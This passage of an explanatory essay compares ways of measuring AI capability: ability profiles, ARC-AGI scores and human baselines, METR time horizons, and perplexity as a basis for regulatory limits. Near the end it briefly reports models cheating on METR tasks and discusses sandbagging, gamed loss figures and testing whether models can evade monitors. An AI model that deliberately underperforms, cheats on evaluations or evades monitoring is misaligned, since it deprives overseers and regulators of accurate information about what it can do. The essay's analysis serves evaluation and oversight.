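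The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. In the first column of results, the unseen questions come from familiar tasks. In the other two, the researchers held back entire tasks or entire benchmarks. Most of the comparisons come from the supplement to the *Nature* version of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026).

| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
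|---|---|---|---|
| The model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The six most informative ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Average accuracy is an unfairly weak baseline because it gives every question the same chance of success and so can't score above 0.5. The second row, which uses GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, is a better test of a single scale.

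This one number provides about two thirds of the full profile's improvement over chance on familiar and new tasks, and about four fifths on new benchmarks. The profile still predicts better, but its advantage shrinks to about 0.05 on the least familiar material, where a user would need it most. Zhou and colleagues' 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, so the team thinks more varied training questions would help, which is plausible but not yet shown.

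The unusualness, length and guessability of questions predict performance on familiar tasks slightly better than the difficulty rating does, but clearly worse on new benchmarks. Benchmark results are therefore predictable partly because of how the questions are built, and predictions that rely on this work poorly for questions built differently.

*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research for a general audience, says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy. This figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not a share of correct predictions. On new tasks, its AUROC was 0.85. A share of correct predictions would also be easy to misread. OpenAI's o1 answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly, so someone who predicted success on every question would be right 84 per cent of the time.

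The profile is more useful for explaining differences that an overall score hides. Llama 3.1 405B answered 68 per cent of all questions correctly, and a reasoning model with only 14 billion parameters answered 70 per cent. In general, the very large models scored higher on the knowledge scales, while the reasoning models were stronger in logic and quantities. Although these two models have almost the same average, a company would probably choose one for answering medical questions and the other for checking calculations.

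Rating every question is a lot of work, but evaluators may not need all the questions. Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same profiles from 6,179 questions, and *Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to choose smaller test sets.

The published comparison covers models that are now old, and even some of those rarely failed. o1 still answered many level 5 questions correctly, so there were few failures to show where its limits lay. Testing whether the method predicts current models' failures equally well would require harder questions.

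### ARC-AGI-1 as an early warning

A test could also be useful for showing that a new kind of AI system has arrived. *ARC-AGI-3* claims that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to identify precisely when leading AI models began to show fluid reasoning. The paper also says that the first two versions of the benchmark signalled the advances behind today's programming agents.

Good evidence supports part of this claim. Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely moved for years and then jumped with o3, while scores on many other benchmarks rose steadily. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI-1 would have noticed an important change.

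The word "only" is harder to defend. OpenAI had already reported large gains in competition mathematics when it introduced o1 in September 2024, three months before o3's result. The demand scales also separate reasoning models from others, using questions from ordinary benchmarks. When the relevant information was hard to identify, models without step-by-step reasoning generally plateaued around level 4, while reasoning models still had some success beyond it. Zhou and colleagues did this analysis after the event, so it gave no early warning, but it shows that other benchmarks also contained the signal.

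A high score on ARC-AGI-1 did not reliably signal a breakthrough in general reasoning either. The search program that won the 2020 competition scored about four times as high as GPT-4o did in 2024, and nobody considered it such a breakthrough. High scores did signal one for general-purpose models that had not been built for the puzzles, though even o3 had trained on the public puzzles.

One success chosen in hindsight is also weak evidence of how often a test would miss a change or raise a false alarm. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent on the third version, although it had already settled a famous mathematical conjecture. Anyone who took that score as a measure of general reasoning would have badly underestimated the model.

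### Tasks without an answer key

*ARC-AGI-3* suggests a limit on what scores on the earlier ARC-AGI tests could predict. It argues that reasoning models can automate work in a field if they know enough about it and its answers can be checked exactly. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but it is much harder to check automatically whether a research question was worth asking.

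In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They tested whether leading AI agents could conduct open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also finds that AI systems match human experts in some fields where answers are easy to check, but lists hard-to-verify tasks among the systems' limitations.

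The rejected papers are evidence of a gap, but they don't show how large it is or whether it is growing. Reviewers also reject many papers by people, so a fair comparison would need human papers written under similar conditions. Developers have released stronger models since the experiment, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly.

If the gap is real, it affects nearly all the evidence that AI scores predict performance. Ruan and colleagues predicted benchmark scores, and even the "new benchmarks" of Zhou and colleagues consisted of questions with known answers. A score can predict success on many such tasks and still predict performance on open-ended work poorly, just as a test of g can predict other test scores better than it predicts job performance.

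To test whether a single score predicts performance on new tasks, researchers could give several dozen models the same open-ended assignments, such as planning a study or advising a small business. Experts would grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Researchers could then check whether the models' overall benchmark scores or their ability profiles predict the grades better. Two experts would need to grade some of the same work to show how often they disagree. If they disagreed often, even a perfect measure of ability would predict their grades poorly.

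## Can one scale compare machines with people and extend beyond them?

A company choosing between two models only needs to know which is better. Other common claims about AI require a scale that does more than rank. "Models improved faster this year than last year" compares the sizes of two improvements. "This system is twice as capable as a person" compares two amounts of capability and assumes that people and machines belong on the same scale.

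### Order, distance and multiples

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Places in a race show who beat whom, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as warming from 20 to 30. A ratio scale also has a true zero, where there is none of the quantity. Weight has one, so a 10-kilo parcel is twice as heavy as a 5-kilo one.

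"Twice as capable" has a definite meaning only on a scale that starts from the lowest possible value, as the kelvin temperature scale does. The Celsius scale puts zero at the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, a ratio of 1.36, and 293 and 283 in kelvins, a ratio of about 1.04.

Test scores form a ratio scale of right answers, because no right answers is a real zero, but that doesn't make them a ratio scale of ability. If Ann gets 60 out of 100 in a mathematics exam and Ben gets 30, Ann is probably the better mathematician. It doesn't follow that she is twice as good, since an easier exam might have given them 95 and 80. The score is linked to the skill that the exam tests, and that skill is linked to whatever the examiner cares about. Both links can be imprecise without upsetting the ranking, as long as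 better mathematicians tend to get more marks. To measure how much better Ann is, both links must be precise enough that an extra mark always stands for the same extra ability.

Any graph of AI progress has this problem because its vertical axis needs a quantity. The table shows made-up results for the best model of each year and two ways of rescaling them.

| Year | Tasks solved out of 100 | Doubling scale | Logarithmic scale |
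|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 20 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 30 | 8 | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 40 | 16 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | 50 | 32 | 3.3 |

If $s$ is the number of tasks solved, the doubling scale is $2^{s/10}$ and the logarithmic scale is $\log_2(s/5)$. All three columns put the models in the same order, but progress is steady in tasks solved, accelerates on the doubling scale and slows on the logarithmic one. Physicists have a theory that picks out the right scale for temperature, but nobody has one for general capability, so we can't tell from the results which column shows the true rate of progress.

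The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem, because its intervals come from the assumption that success follows the same S-shaped curve on every benchmark. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon, a measure based on the length of tasks, began to grow 40 per cent faster that October. Reasoning models arrived at roughly this time, so the acceleration may well be real. But both measures join older, easier tests to newer, harder ones. If the newer tests separate models more sharply and the fitted curve doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress would seem to speed up once models reached them. Both measures could have this fault, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

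Some comparisons of distance require only the order of the scores. In the table, the improvement from 2022 to 2026 is larger than the one from 2023 to 2024 on any scale that keeps the order, because the longer period contains the shorter one. Comparing the improvement from 2022 to 2023 with the one from 2025 to 2026 requires an interval scale, and most arguments about whether AI is speeding up depend on comparisons of this kind.

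### What counts as human level

To place people on its scale, ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco on the games of ARC-AGI-3. It paid participants about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. They saw each game only once and had one attempt at it, and nobody told them the test was related to AI.

ARC Prize describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people solved each game. This is partly by design, because ARC Prize revised or excluded games that proved too difficult. In the public data, only 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent) ended in a full solution. Excluding the game lp85, which accounts for 54 of the attempts, raises the figure only to 45 per cent. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

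"Human level" can therefore mean different things. A group of ten people usually includes somebody who can finish a given game, but a typical person fails at more than half of the games. OpenAI's estimate that the average tester would score 48 per cent is consistent with this. A machine with that score would be about as good as the average participant, yet less than halfway to the score that ARC Prize treats as matching human performance. A score of 100 per cent is closer to what a team would get if it had a competent player for every level.

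ARC Prize has also changed the human baseline for each level, which was originally the second-best player's number of moves. On at least one level, players could not see the shortest route from the start, and an unlucky early choice made that route impossible. Scoring against a very efficient run therefore partly rewarded luck, so ARC Prize switched to the median player.

Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 22, 30, 34 and 60 moves, and a machine takes 30. The machine scores $(22/30)^2$, or 54 per cent, if the baseline is the second-best player, and 100 per cent if it is the median player. In practice, the new baseline and a higher cap on level scores together raised overall scores by only about half a percentage point.

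The median also covers only the people who finished the level. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two. Only two people finished bp35, so if the public data include everyone who set the baseline, the baseline for its last level comes from the slower of the two, who got further than 12 of the 14 players. When only two or three people finish a level, the median player under this rule is also the second-best, so the change makes no difference. This is true of the last level in 5 of the 25 public games.

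The caps on level and game scores leave the scale almost no room above human performance. If people need 30 moves to finish a level, a machine that needs 27 scores the same as one that needs 25. Removing the caps would help only a little, because every level has a shortest solution. If that solution takes 25 moves, the best possible score is $(30/25)^2$, or 144 per cent, however capable the machine is. The designers could make harder games, but games too hard for people to finish would have no human baseline.

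### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of human work. One reason, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), was that ordinary benchmarks can't meaningfully compare models as far apart in ability as GPT-2 and o1. Hours are also easier to interpret than points on an index.

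METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes a type of average (the geometric mean) of the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve to their success rates:

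$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ is how long the task takes a person. The model's 50 per cent time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula again, but with difficulty fixed in advance by human working time.

For a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1, the formula gives an 80 per cent chance of success on a 1-hour task, 50 per cent on a 4-hour task and 20 per cent on a 16-hour task. The horizon is measured in the time people need for a task, and AI agents usually finish several times faster.

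Time horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a long-run doubling time of about six and a half months (196.5 days).

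This scale includes people because its unit is their working time, and it can extend beyond human level. A model that can finish a month's human work in an afternoon has a longer horizon than one that can finish only a day's work. But a task that no person has done has no measured length, so the scale can't include it. Even a solved problem can have an unclear length. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, after other mathematicians had failed for more than three centuries, and neither figure is clearly the right length for that task.

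In practice the set of tasks runs out much sooner. In March 2026, METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added longer tasks, but it will have to keep doing so as models improve.

Near the limit, the estimate also depends heavily on the choice of tasks and curve. When METR (2026) counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. It fell because a single curve has to fit all the tasks. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, so removing them makes it steeper and it reaches 50 per cent at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the same model's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because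 it had done very well on a handful of machine-learning problems among them.

Models can also cheat on tests that give scores in hours. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and counted the model's attempts to cheat.

Even a precise horizon would measure only particular kinds of work. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can usually check the results. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and finds that agents do much worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Even within METR's test, length doesn't fully determine difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50%-success horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed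 results on the rest.

The hours also depend on who does the work. METR's professionals are new to each task, like freelancers in their first week, and METR thinks that people who know the project would be faster. If experienced staff took half as long on every task, every model's horizon would halve, but the ratios between horizons would stay the same, as they should on a ratio scale when the unit changes.

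Human working time is therefore a true ratio scale, but capability need not be proportional to it. If it were, the 7 hours that Opus 4.6 gained would be a bigger advance than the 5 hours gained in the whole previous history of AI, which is hard to believe. More plausibly, the time people need rises steeply as tasks get harder. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon before analysing it, which turns doublings into equal steps. Going from one-second tasks to five-hour tasks then takes about 14 steps, and going from 5 hours to 12 takes about 1.3. This seems far more sensible, but it is still a choice of scale, and it turns the exponential curve into a roughly straight line.

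### Predicting the next piece of text

A language model first learns to predict text in a stage called pretraining. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, rewards the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from pretraining. He proposes using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

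To calculate perplexity, testers show a model a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave the token that actually came next the probability $p_i$, its loss and perplexity over $N$ tokens are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Suppose a text has four tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its average loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83, so it is about as uncertain as a choice among 2.83 equally likely options. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, but real text is never completely predictable.

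Unlike most tests, perplexity doesn't require anyone to write questions or know the right answers, because the text itself supplies the answers. Its ceiling depends on how predictable the text is, not on human ability. Developers can also measure it during pretraining, long before they have a finished model to test. If the text is private, the model can't have memorised it.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. Loss is a ratio scale of prediction error on a particular text, but no known formula converts it into capability, so the 23 per cent drop does not mean that the later models were 23 per cent more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer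 on AI risk, says in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

Lower perplexity doesn't even guarantee more right answers. Suppose one model always gives the correct next token a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6. Its first choice is always wrong, but its perplexity is 2.5. Another model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 in four cases out of five, and 0.001 in the fifth. Its first choice is right 80 per cent of the time, yet its perplexity is 4.3, because confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that the more accurate model doesn't always have the lower perplexity. The example above is extreme, though. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, criticises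 the proposal on other grounds but agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Comparing models from different developers is harder. If two models predict the same text equally well overall, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses might be 1.00 and 1.25, giving perplexities of 2.7 and 3.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the developers would still need to use the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

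### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He objects to a limit based on loss mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports the figures he used, which combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

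| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss but very different scores. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan found the same pattern in three versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

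This is a strong objection, and it depends only on the order of the scores, so it would hold even if the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 had no definite size. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about a longer period, noting that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. Pretraining has improved a great deal since GPT-5.2, so loss would have missed most of the progress between those two models and picked up much more of the progress afterward.

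Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measurement. Companies normally want high scores, so testers worry about leaked questions. But under a capability limit, a company that wants to continue development has a reason to make its model look weak. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Kaplan thinks developers could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost. Keeping the test questions private doesn't prevent this, because a developer can make a model do badly on them without knowing what they are.

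He also warns that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning. He thinks this could make models more likely to act against people's intentions, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. The size of this effect is uncertain, but the incentive is clear enough because the limit wouldn't cover reinforcement learning.

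### What a regulator would need

The type of scale a regulator needs depends on the rule. A fixed limit, such as "no model above this level without outside testing", requires only a ranking of models and a cutoff. A limit on the speed of progress requires an interval scale, because otherwise a company could be within the limit on one scale and over it on another. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. If such a limit is defined by how far AI may exceed people, it requires an interval scale that includes people. OpenAI's yardstick, perplexity, doesn't include them.

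| | Includes people | Room above people | Covers training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 score | Yes | Almost none | Yes |
| Time horizon | Yes, through the unit | Yes, if people can do the tasks | Yes |
| Perplexity | No | Yes | No |

The time horizon comes closest to what a regulator would need for a fixed limit. It measures the finished system, non-specialists can understand its unit, and outside evaluators can measure it the same way at every company that gives them access. It would suit a rule about autonomous software work much better than a rule about general intelligence, and the regulator would have to allow for a wide margin of error. It can't support a precise limit on the rate of progress, because whether progress exceeded the limit would depend on whether the regulator measured growth in hours or in doublings.

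A limit also has to catch models that are more capable than they look. Kaplan argues that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound, so a very low loss is good evidence that a model is powerful, but a higher loss doesn't show that it is weak. The same is largely true of task-based tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 though it was capable of much more, and a model that deliberately underperformed would also get a low score. A regulator could therefore use low perplexity during pretraining to trigger closer inspection, but could not clear a model for release because its perplexity was high.

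For that decision, Kaplan wants developers to report a capability index after all training is complete, to test directly whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies to check the results. The monitoring test doesn't require a scale of general capability, because the regulator has a reason to stop a model that can evade its monitors even if nobody can say how much more intelligent it is than the previous one.
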